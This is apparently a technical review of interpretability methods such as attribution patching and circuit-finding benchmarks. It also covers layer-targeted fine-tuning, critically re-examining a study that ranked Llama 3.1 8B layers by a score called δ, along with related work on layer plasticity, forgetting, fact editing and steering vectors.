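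Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that gradients can underestimate the importance of the vectors that determine attention weights when attention is saturated. If a token already receives nearly all of the attention, small changes to these vectors make almost no difference, although swapping one completely might. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the attention weights exactly after each swap and use gradients only for the later steps. Doing this for all such vectors together takes less computing than two forward passes.

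The loss can saturate too. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one a probability of 99%, which corresponds to a logit difference of 4.6. If a swap reverses this to −4.6, the loss rises from 0.01 to 4.6, but the gradient of the loss before the swap predicts a rise of only 0.09. Measuring the logit difference instead avoids this source of error.

Kramár and colleagues also found errors from cancellation. Suppose a state adds 10 to the output directly and subtracts 9 through its effect on later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the subtracted part by 10%, the estimate falls to 0.1. To catch such cases, they repeat the backward pass once for every layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

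Normalisation can make the gradient estimate inaccurate when the swapped state points in a very different direction. Suppose a state changes from (5, 0) to (0, 5) and is then divided by its length, so the normalised state changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The gradient at (5, 0) predicts the rise in the second number but no fall in the first, because normalisation cancels small changes along the state's own direction. Treating the length as a constant 5 when computing the gradient gives the exact result here. Kramár and colleagues expect this adjustment to help most with whole hidden states, but they left testing it to later work.

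### What each method costs

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of texts, and this covers every layer and token. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), the same number of passes is enough to score every connection between components. For 15 pairs and 32 layers, the totals are:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
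| δ | 30 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 30 | 15 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps between the two texts' embeddings | 90 | 75 |
| Exact patching of each layer's update | 510 | 0 |
| Exact patching of each layer at each of 20 tokens | 9,630 | 0 |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so attribution patching takes about twice as much as calculating δ. Exact patching of the 32 updates takes about 17 times as much as calculating δ, which is still little for short texts. Exact patching could therefore be practical for Rao's 15 pairs, with a question added to each text.

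The five-step version blends the embeddings of the two texts and runs the blend through the network, so one set of runs covers all layers. The hidden states can also be blended at each layer separately, but that takes 2,400 forward and 2,400 backward passes here, more than exact patching of the same 32 sites would need.

### A check with a known answer

Replacing the hidden states of all tokens after any one layer with those from the other run reproduces the other run's output. The attribution scores at each layer should therefore add up to the difference between the two outputs. If the logit difference is 3 for the correct text and −1 for the incorrect text, the scores at each layer should sum to −4. A sum of −1.5 at layer 10 would mean that the linear estimate misses more than half of the effect there.

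This check needs no extra passes. It is strict because swapping all tokens is a larger change than swapping one. But errors at different tokens can cancel and still produce a correct sum. Perfect estimates would give every layer the same total, so a ranking of layers has to use each layer's own update or separate tokens, as with exact patching.

### How close the estimates come to patching

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They ranked neurons and parts of attention heads by their estimated effects, then patched them in that order until they had found those with the largest true effects. This took fewer passes than any alternative they tried, including patching components in groups. The method still worked, though somewhat less well, when the two texts were unrelated snippets instead of a matched pair.

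These results concern the ranking of small components by effect. Kramár and colleagues did not measure how closely the estimated effect sizes matched the true ones, and they did not test whole layers. They suggest ordinary patching for whole layers, because a larger change is more likely to have nonlinear effects.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, did measure sizes. They took the five attention heads with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a share of the range of true effects. They also tried a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes:

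corrected estimate = d · ∇M + ½ dᵀHd

Here d is the difference between the two states, ∇M is the gradient and H contains the second derivatives. For f(x) = x², moving from 1 to 3 raises f by 8. The slope at 1 predicts 4, and the correction supplies the other 4. The correction does nothing for min(x, 1) at x = 2, where the second derivative is also zero, but splitting the path into several steps helps there. The errors for Llama 3.1 8B were:

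| Task | Attribution patching | Corrected | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming who received an object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Completing a date with a later year | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

Gradients alone may not explain the poor result on factual recall, which matters for anyone studying sentences like those about water. Integrated gradients and the five-step correction should both approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, their errors on factual recall were nearly identical, at 40.6% and 40.7%. Because the two methods give similar results that differ from the reference, they may be estimating a slightly different swap from the one used to compute the reference.

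The correction also takes more compute than measuring the effect exactly. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per attention head for the correction, or ten with five steps, while exact patching takes one forward pass per head. Their warning score, which compares the size of the correction with the original estimate, is only moderately reliable. In Pythia-410M, it flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were off by that much.

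A later paper, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), more sensibly uses the extra computing for exact patches. It found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2, and that each component tended to err in the same direction on different prompts. Averaging over more pairs therefore doesn't remove the error. Measuring the error on some prompts and subtracting it on others reduced the error in average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models.

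The most direct evidence about layers comes from models that control robots from images and written instructions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in two of these models. In one, π0.5, the effects from the two methods were almost uncorrelated (0.09). For changes involving direction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change, while activation patching gave a negative one. For the other types, the estimates were fairly good in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones. An error that grows with depth is especially harmful for comparing layers, because it changes their ranking even if each estimate has the right sign. Language models may behave differently, but nothing in the method prevents the same error in them.

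### Finding circuits

Much of the other evidence comes from the search for circuits, small sets of connections that carry out a task. Researchers test a circuit by replacing the values on every connection outside it with values from a contrasting text. Faithfulness is the share of the normal output that remains, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) searched for circuits among the 32,491 connections of GPT-2 small in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. For phrases such as "The keys on the cabinet", which need a plural verb, plain attribution patching found circuits with no faithfulness until they contained 1,000 connections, because it missed an essential connection from the embeddings to the first feed-forward network. Integrated gradients with five steps found that connection. On all six tasks, the circuits found with integrated gradients were at least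 as faithful as those found with plain attribution patching.

Estimates from integrated gradients had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects of patching on every task, higher than estimates from plain gradients. But over all connections, the ranking from plain gradients agreed better with the exact ranking, and integrated gradients were generally ahead only among the top 50 or so. On the task of naming who received an object, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly exceeded 0.8.

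Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging the gradients from the two original texts, with no points in between. This did about as well as integrated gradients on all tasks except verb agreement. It is also exact for min(x, 1) between 0 and 2, where the gradients at the two ends are 1 and 0 and average to ½, but only because the bend lies halfway.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that includes Llama 3.1 8B. They measured faithfulness at many circuit sizes and calculated how far it was from 1 on average, so 0 is the best score. These are some of the results for Llama:

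| Method | Recipient | Arithmetic | Simple multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Similarity between vectors | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Attribution patching, components | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, connections | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

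The similarity method keeps a connection if the vector that one component writes closely resembles the vector that another reads. It uses no interventions or gradients. It did far worse than gradients for connections on every task, and twice it did worse than a random circuit. This is evidence against relying on vector geometry in the model Rao studied, although the method compares vectors within one run and δ compares two runs.

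Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients work best on average across models. In Llama, plain attribution patching did at least as well on four of the five tasks, so the extra passes that integrated gradients require seem to have helped little there. Whole components score poorly partly because including one counts as including all its outgoing connections. The benchmark doesn't rank layers, which are coarser still.

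A good benchmark score also doesn't prove that a method accurately estimates the effects of single connections. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, circuits from exact patching scored 0.49 on the recipient task, while plain gradients scored 0.15 and integrated gradients 0.02. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. They also note that the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together.

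According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants did particularly well on the benchmark by combining several methods and by discarding components whose contributions were unstable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used the same benchmark to test RelP, a method that replaces ordinary gradients with other rules for passing importance backwards through the network.

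### Does the score depend on what the model learned?

An importance score can look plausible even if it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image model's decision. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output, and checked whether the highlighted pixels changed. They also compared normal models with models that had memorised randomly shuffled labels. Plain gradients changed considerably in both tests. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant, barely changed when the weights were randomised, so they can't explain what a model has learned.

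With random weights, integrated gradients produced scores whose signs were unrelated to the original ones, but whose absolute sizes still followed the outline of the object. This happened because the method multiplies gradients by the input, and the input can dominate the product.

Attribution patching has the same form, with the difference between two states in place of the image. That difference often grows with depth, so absolute scores could rise through the network for reasons unrelated to the question being studied. One control is to repeat the calculation for an irrelevant output, such as the logit of "cat" minus that of "table". If the layers keep the same ranking, it is weak evidence about which layers matter for correctness. The test with random weights would also work for δ. If an untrained copy of Llama showed a similar rise across layers, the rise could not be evidence of learned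 knowledge.

### Gradients on correct and irrelevant answers

In *What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking*, Li, Li and Zhou (2024) compared gradients on correct and irrelevant answers well before Rao compared hidden states. They estimated how strongly training on each answer would change a layer's attention weights by taking the nuclear norm of each gradient matrix, which is the sum of its singular values. A matrix with singular values 3 and 4 has a nuclear norm of 7 and an ordinary length, or Frobenius norm, of 5.

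The irrelevant answers came from shuffling final answers between questions or, for worked solutions, shuffling individual sentences. In Qwen2-1.5B, gradients on correct and shuffled final answers differed by less than 1%. For detailed worked solutions to common-sense questions, gradient norms on the shuffled versions differed from those on the correct ones by 41% to 50% on average, with the largest gaps in layers 0 to 4. On facts from Wikipedia, correct and irrelevant answers again gave almost identical gradients.

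Li and colleagues suggest that models can partly recognise irrelevant reasoning. A simpler explanation is that sentences taken from different solutions don't follow from one another, so the model predicts them badly, and the gradient of the loss grows with the prediction error. A small model that can't solve a problem without writing out the steps may also assign about the same probability to the right and wrong final answers.

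The early layers stand out in the gradient study, while nine of Rao's ten layers are at the end of the network. The results are compatible because the gradient study measured how training would change weights and used incoherent text, while Rao measured distances between hidden states on text with small errors. In 2025 Li's group extended the gradient method with measures of how many directions a gradient is spread across and how similar gradients are. That work dealt mainly with the quality of training data.

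### When gradients can replace patching

Gradients are most useful when there are too many sites to patch one by one. The 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, for example, has about 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. A single neuron also usually changes the state very little, so a linear estimate is likely to be right.

Even then, the estimates should serve as a filter. Researchers can patch the highest-ranked sites exactly to find false positives, and patch a random sample of the rest to get some idea of what the gradients missed. Zhang and colleagues show that such a sample can also improve the remaining estimates. On a single prompt, many errors have the same sign, so shifting those estimates by the sample's median error made them more accurate.

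Gradients are a poor substitute for exact patching when scoring whole layers. Swapping a layer's update is a large change, the errors in the gradient estimate may grow with depth, and Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 updates to test. Attribution patching is reasonable for a first look, or for long texts where every token at every layer needs its own score. Exact patching is worth the 480 extra forward passes if the result will decide which layers to protect, remove or train.

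## Fine-tuning the chosen layers

Rao ranked layers by δ to decide which to train. In his experiment, training the layers he chose gave a better model than training others, but every model he trained scored lower than the one he started from. In other experiments, the best layers to train were at the start, in the middle or throughout the network, depending on the model and the task.

### What LoRA trains

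A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes this matrix, W₀, and adds the product of two narrow ones:

W = W₀ + BA

B has 4,096 rows and r columns, A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and training changes only A and B. The number r, called the rank, limits how complex the change BA can be. In a 2-by-2 example with rank 1, if B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, 0), then BA has the rows (3, 0) and (6, 0), which are both multiples of A. Rao used a rank of 64, which gives 524,288 trainable numbers, about 3% of the number in the original matrix.

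He applied LoRA to seven matrices in each of ten layers and reports 42.6 million trainable parameters. At rank 64, the matrix sizes of Llama 3.1 8B give 52.4 million, so either the reported count is wrong or the setup differed from his description.

### Four combinations of layers

Rao also trained what he calls scalers, which adjust the positional encoding. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 32 attention heads share eight sets of key vectors. He gave each set its own scaler, a trainable number α that changes the RoPE base for the keys but not for the queries. Ten layers therefore have 80 scalers.

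He placed LoRA and the scalers either on the ten layers with the highest δ (0 and 23 to 31) or on ten random layers from the rest of the network (2, 3, 4, 7, 9, 14, 18, 19, 21 and 22). The training data contained 95,000 examples of code, 30,000 of mathematics and 20,000 of general instructions. Each run used at most 3,000 steps of 16 examples, or about a third of the data.

The benchmarks test general knowledge (MMLU), graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (HumanEval+), competition mathematics (MATH), school mathematics in several languages (MGSM) and school science (ARC-Challenge). All scores are percentages:

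| Model | MMLU | GPQA | HumanEval+ | MATH | MGSM | ARC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 68.88 | 35.49 | 68.90 | 31.46 | 45.67 | 56.66 | 51.18 |
| Both on high-δ layers | 68.53 | 34.82 | 67.07 | 28.95 | 43.60 | 56.14 | 49.85 |
| LoRA on high-δ, scalers on random layers | 67.21 | 34.82 | 60.37 | 25.04 | 43.45 | 56.23 | 47.85 |
| LoRA on random, scalers on high-δ layers | 67.18 | 31.70 | 60.37 | 28.12 | 39.78 | 53.16 | 46.72 |
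| Both on random layers | 64.01 | 26.56 | 51.22 | 22.87 | 34.04 | 52.65 | 41.89 |

Using the high-δ layers for both beats using random layers for both by 3.5 to 15.8 points. Putting only the scalers on random layers gives the same score as the high-δ layers on GPQA, nearly the same on MGSM and a slightly higher one on ARC. Rao's statement that using the high-δ layers for both beats every alternative by 4 to 16 points is therefore roughly true only of the comparison with random layers for both.

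Starting from random layers for both interventions, moving LoRA to the high-δ layers raises the average by 5.96 points, and moving the scalers raises it by 4.83. Moving both raises it by 7.96. He reports this as a synergy, although the combined gain is less than the sum of the separate gains, 10.79.

### Training made the model worse

The untouched model beat the fully targeted one on all six benchmarks, though some of the gaps are tiny. On HumanEval+, the difference is three of 164 problems. The other three combinations did worse on average.

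Rao acknowledges the losses on MMLU and GPQA and attributes them to training data dominated by code and mathematics. That explanation doesn't account for why the fully targeted model lost the most on MATH, MGSM and HumanEval+, which test the subjects that made up most of its training. He also points out that the fully targeted model came within 1.2 points of Claude 3.5 Haiku on HumanEval+, but Llama had scored higher than Haiku before fine-tuning.

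The experiment may therefore show where this training does the least harm. Changes to early layers pass through most of the network and give later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on, while changes near the end leave most of the computation as it was. If this explains the result, the high-δ layers did better because they are late in the network, regardless of what δ measures.

Some of the harm may come from the scalers. Each is computed as

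α = 0.1 + 9.9 × σ(w)

where w is the number that training adjusts and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Rao says that α starts near 1, which would leave the positional encoding unchanged. His appendix gives a starting w of 2.2, but σ(2.2) is about 0.9, so α would start at 9.0. A starting w of about −2.3 would have given 1.

After training, all 80 scalers lay between 7.3 and 9.0. They probably started at 9.0 and drifted slightly down, although Rao interprets the values as the model learning to scale α up. If they did start at 9.0, all four runs began with distorted positions in ten layers. Rao's formula multiplies the key base by √α, here 3, but leaves the query base unchanged, so the attention score between two tokens no longer depends only on the distance between them.

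HumanEval+ shows the largest gap between the combinations, but the models appear to have been tested on it without the scalers they had trained with. The software that ran this benchmark rejects models with scalers, and Rao instructs users to delete the scalers before testing.

### Comparisons that are missing

Every run included scalers, so the most useful additional run would use LoRA alone on the same two sets of layers. A comparison with LoRA on all 32 layers would test whether choosing layers helps.

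Training layers 22 to 31 would test whether δ itself is useful. This set differs from Rao's only in having layer 22 instead of layer 0, and choosing it takes no measurement. If it does as well, δ adds nothing to the simple rule of training late layers. Training this set would also be faster, because gradients only have to go back to layer 22 instead of through the whole network to layer 0. Training ten layers chosen by gradients would show whether δ is better than another score that takes little compute.

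Rao used only one random control set and excluded the high-δ layers from the draw, so the set isn't representative of the network. The random set's average layer number is 11.9, compared with 24.3 for the high-δ set. Drawing several sets from all 32 layers would separate the effect of δ from that of depth, and repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much the scores vary by chance. Training that improves the model would also make a better test, because the layers where training does the least harm may not be the ones where it helps most.

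### The best layers change with the task

Training did improve a close relative of Rao's model in the experiments of Shao and colleagues. They applied LoRA to different regions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also at rank 64, and averaged the accuracy over four runs. The first three tasks test logic and GSM8K tests school mathematics:

| Layers trained | ProofWriter | FOLIO | LogicalDeduction | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
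| None | 45.7% | 55.4% | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| 0 and 1 | 37.3% | 53.4% | 45.7% | 74.0% |
| 2 to 19 or 21 | 57.7% | 58.2% | 53.6% | 67.9% |
| 20 or 22 to 29 | 48.1% | 56.7% | 46.8% | 65.2% |
| 30 and 31 | 46.4% | 55.5% | 45.3% | 56.5% |
| All | 56.1% | 52.1% | 53.3% | 67.8% |

The late layers, where δ is largest, were never the best choice. On the logic tasks this comparison is unfair, because the best region has 18 or 20 layers and therefore many more trainable parameters. The first two layers can be compared fairly with the last two, and they did far better on GSM8K and far worse on ProofWriter. On GSM8K, training only the first two also beat training all 32, with a sixteenth of the trainable parameters.

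Shao and colleagues used their compression tests to choose a region for each task in advance. Training the chosen region gave the best result of the regions on all four tasks in Llama, and again on all four in Qwen2-7B-Instruct. This is less impressive because they chose the largest region in seven of the eight cases. The one striking success was GSM8K in Llama, where they chose only layers 0 and 1. In Qwen2, training any of the regions lowered GSM8K accuracy, from 78.9% to between 72.3% and 75.8%, so the best region was the one where training did the least harm.

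Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, kept the number of layers fixed at five. They ranked layers by a score called resnorm, which divides the gradient norm by the typical size of the activations that the trained weights receive. The score tends to be highest in early layers, where activations are small. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-8B:

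| Layers trained | GSM8K | HellaSwag | SVAMP | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with the highest resnorm, mostly early | 75.8% | 79.4% | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Five with middling resnorm | 70.0% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 53.4% |
| Five with the lowest resnorm, mostly late | 61.3% | 74.3% | 53.7% | 50.4% |
| Five spread evenly | 68.4% | 79.1% | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| All | 70.4% | 89.3% | 59.3% | 55.7% |

On GSM8K, fine-tuning the early layers scored more than 14 points higher than fine-tuning the late ones, but on SVAMP, another set of school mathematics problems, the choice of five layers made little difference. In LLaMA2-7B, every choice of five layers scored between 5% and 11% on SVAMP, while training all layers scored 39%. The best of several small sets of layers can therefore still perform much worse than training all of them.

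Gradient norms alone did not reliably identify the best layers. On GSM8K in Qwen3-8B, they peaked in the middle of the network, but the early layers, where they were smallest, gave the best result. A simplified case of the theory in Xu and colleagues shows how this can happen. If a layer has one trainable number, the loss has gradient g with respect to it, and curvature H measures how quickly that gradient changes, the largest possible reduction in loss is approximately

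gain = g² / (2H)

The gain is 0.5 for a layer with a gradient of 2 and a curvature of 4, and 1 for a layer with a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 0.5. The second layer benefits more despite its smaller gradient because its loss keeps falling for longer.

Late layers have a practical advantage in training speed. Training only the five layers with the lowest resnorm was 55% to 75% faster than training all of Qwen3-8B, while training only the five with the highest was 32% to 45% faster.

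### Necessity and plasticity

If fine-tuning changes some layers more than others, one might expect those to be the layers the model already relies on. Abbes and colleagues tested this on ten tasks by comparing each layer's necessity, the rise in loss from bypassing it, with its plasticity:

plasticity(ℓ) = |ΔW(ℓ)|

ΔW(ℓ) is the change that LoRA training makes to the layer's weights, and its size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They computed the rank correlation between the two scores for each task and averaged over the tasks:

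| Model | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.01 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −0.25 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.23 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.06 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.07 |

The correlation is negative in all eight transformers with up to 14 billion parameters, although it is already close to zero in Qwen3 14B. Neighbouring layers depend on each other here too, so agreement across models is better evidence than the correlation within any one model. But the eight models come from only two families. In four Mamba models, which use a recurrent mechanism instead of attention, the correlation is positive, between 0.22 and 0.28.

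In Llama 3.1 8B, layer 0 accounts for 54% of the total necessity, while the most plastic layers are typically 24 to 31. Leaving out layer 0 changes the correlation only from −0.62 to −0.59, so the pattern doesn't depend on that layer. In the two largest models, the early layers are still the most necessary. In Qwen3 32B, fine-tuning also changes some early layers a lot, which Abbes and colleagues think explains why the model's correlation is near zero.

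LoRA might favour late layers, so they also trained all the weights of 13 models without it. The correlation with necessity had the same sign as with LoRA in every model, and was −0.42 in Llama 3.1 8B. Dividing each change by the size of the original weights did not alter the overall pattern.

Another control compared attention only with attention, and feed-forward networks only with feed-forward networks. The correlations stayed negative in Llama 3.1 8B (−0.58 and −0.27) but were close to zero in Qwen3 8B (−0.07 and +0.15). The negative correlation between necessity and plasticity in Qwen3 8B may therefore depend on which parts of a layer one compares.

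Abbes and colleagues then compared both scores with other measures of importance. These are average correlations over transformers:

| Measure | With necessity | With plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | +0.47 | −0.66 |
| Resnorm | +0.46 | −0.89 |
| ShapLoRA, a sensitivity score | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| TELL-TALE, which tests which layers a task can do without | −0.32 | +0.65 |
| Activation norm | −0.35 | +0.84 |

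They did not test δ, but it would probably fall near activation norm, since both tend to grow with depth and layers 24 to 31 are all among Rao's ten. If it does, δ mostly picks out layers that change a lot in training, which are not necessarily the layers the model needs or the best ones to train.

Training the most plastic layers had mixed results in Llama 3.1 8B. Training the six most plastic layers on code gave a perplexity of 1.36 on HumanEval (lower is better), compared with 1.86 for the six least plastic. On five multiple-choice tests, however, the most plastic layers averaged 47.1% and the least plastic 54.9%.

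### Forgetting a task just learned

Abbes and colleagues also measured forgetting by training either the most or the least plastic layers on task A, then the same layers on task B. The forgetting ratio is the perplexity on task A after training on B divided by the perplexity on task A before, so a ratio of 1 means no forgetting.

| Model | Perplexity on A before B, most plastic | Perplexity on A before B, least plastic | Forgetting ratio, most plastic | Forgetting ratio, least plastic |
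|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.01 | 2.22 | 2.67 | 2.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.80 | 2.05 | 2.86 | 2.57 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.87 | 2.24 | 6.83 | 2.67 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.52 | 1.98 | 2.66 | 2.22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.39 | 1.55 | 2.85 | 2.18 |

Fine-tuning the most plastic layers caused more forgetting in all five transformers, though by far the most in the smallest. The difference was not significant in the Mamba-style models. The paper's explanation is that training on successive tasks changes the same few late layers of a transformer, so each new task partly overwrites earlier ones.

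The most plastic layers had also learned task A better, so they had more to lose. Abbes and colleagues reply that this advantage was only 17% across the transformers, while the forgetting ratio was 39% higher. Their reply doesn't work for Llama 3.1 8B, the model Rao used, because the advantage was 14% and the forgetting ratio was only 11% higher. Multiplying the averages for that model gives a rough final perplexity on task A of 5.1 for the most plastic layers and 5.3 for the least plastic, so the most plastic layers forgot more but ended up about equally good at task A.

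### Two kinds of damage

Fine-tuning late layers did the least damage in Rao's experiment but caused the most forgetting in this one. Both results can be true because the experiments measure different kinds of forgetting. Rao tested abilities that the model had before any fine-tuning, which depend on the whole network. The forgetting ratio measures how much the model loses of what it has just learned in certain layers when those layers are then retrained.

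Suppose fine-tuning on task A raises a weight in layer 30 from 0 to 1, and fine-tuning on task B then lowers it to −0.5. The model loses what it learned for task A, but layers 0 to 29 and most of the abilities that depend on them still work as before. Someone who fine-tunes a model once might therefore prefer late layers, while someone who trains it on a series of tasks might use different layers for each.

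Whether a layer is necessary does not fully explain Rao's result. If training necessary layers did the most harm, training his high-δ set should have hurt performance, because it includes layer 0, which is necessary. Training the set without layer 0 would help show how much that layer matters.

The multiple-choice results are harder to reconcile. Rao found that fine-tuning late layers worked better than fine-tuning random ones on MMLU, GPQA and ARC. Abbes and colleagues, using the same model, found that it worked worse than fine-tuning the least plastic layers on a set of tests that includes these three. They trained six layers at rank 8 for 300 steps, without scalers, and compared them with a different set of layers. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

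### Editing a fact where the model doesn't store it

Fine-tuning changes many behaviours at once, so editing a single fact is a more precise test of whether knowing where a computation happens helps one to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact, the experimenters used causal tracing to find which layers carried it, then replaced it with a false one using an editing method called ROME, changing the feed-forward network at one layer at a time.

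A strong tracing effect at a layer generally did not predict a more successful edit there, although it should if a fact is best edited where the model stores it. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

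These figures partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Most of the 94.7% probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest.

Results were similar in tests where edit success varied more. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* also covers three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and causal tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. They helped most when the edit had to make the model produce the right answer from a noisy prompt, which is almost the same setup as causal tracing.

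The proposed explanation is that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, and an edit to another layer can override what those layers add to the residual stream. The experiments used short factual prompts, so they do not show whether tracing would be a better guide for edits to skills such as arithmetic.

### One trained vector at one layer

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a single vector, an even smaller update than LoRA. They froze all the original weights and added the same vector to the residual stream at every token after one layer. They used reinforcement learning to adjust the vector so that the model would solve more mathematics problems. They repeated this for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested the results on six mathematics benchmarks.

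Training a vector at almost any single layer improved the model, and many layers gave similar gains. No single layer matched the gain from training a vector at every layer together, except when the model always chose its most probable next token, in which case several did.

Vectors trained at different layers gave similar gains but did not all do the same thing. Sinii and colleagues followed the change caused by an early vector through the network and found it nearly perpendicular to the vectors they had trained at later layers. In Qwen, the vectors at every layer except the last produced fairly similar changes at the end of the network, while the last layer's vector worked differently.

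The last layer's vector closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the original Qwen model and the fully trained one, mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the last layer's vector helped less and made the model more likely to begin with "Step".

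The last layer can therefore produce a large gain in mathematics without performing any mathematical computation. The opening word probably leads the model to write a worked solution, which it could already do. Rao's high-δ set includes the last layer of the same Llama model, so training that set could produce a gain partly by changing how answers begin.

### Inferring location from a training gain

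Similar gains at many layers are what one would expect if layers can substitute for each other. Xu and colleagues describe this with an interaction term in the curvature. Suppose two layers each have one trainable number, with a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 1, and the interaction between them is c. Training either layer alone reduces the loss by 0.5, and training both reduces it by

gain = 1 / (1 + c)

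If c is 0, the two gains add up to 1. If c is 0.9, training both layers gives a gain of only 0.53, and training either one alone gives 95% of that. An experimenter who trained only one layer could easily conclude that it was the place to change the behaviour, when training the other would have worked equally well.

If the answer is a single token, a gain from training one layer limits where the computation can happen. Training layer 20, for example, doesn't change the states that enter it for a given text, so whatever improves the answer must either be in those states already or be computed from layer 20 onward. In the invented model that checks sums, training layer 5 works because layer 4 has already computed the exact sum. A failure at an earlier layer is weaker evidence, because the training might have succeeded with a higher rank, more data or a different learning rate.

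When an answer is longer than one word, training the last layer can improve it by triggering computations anywhere in the network. Once the last layer has changed the first word, that word becomes part of the input and passes through every layer as the model writes the next one.
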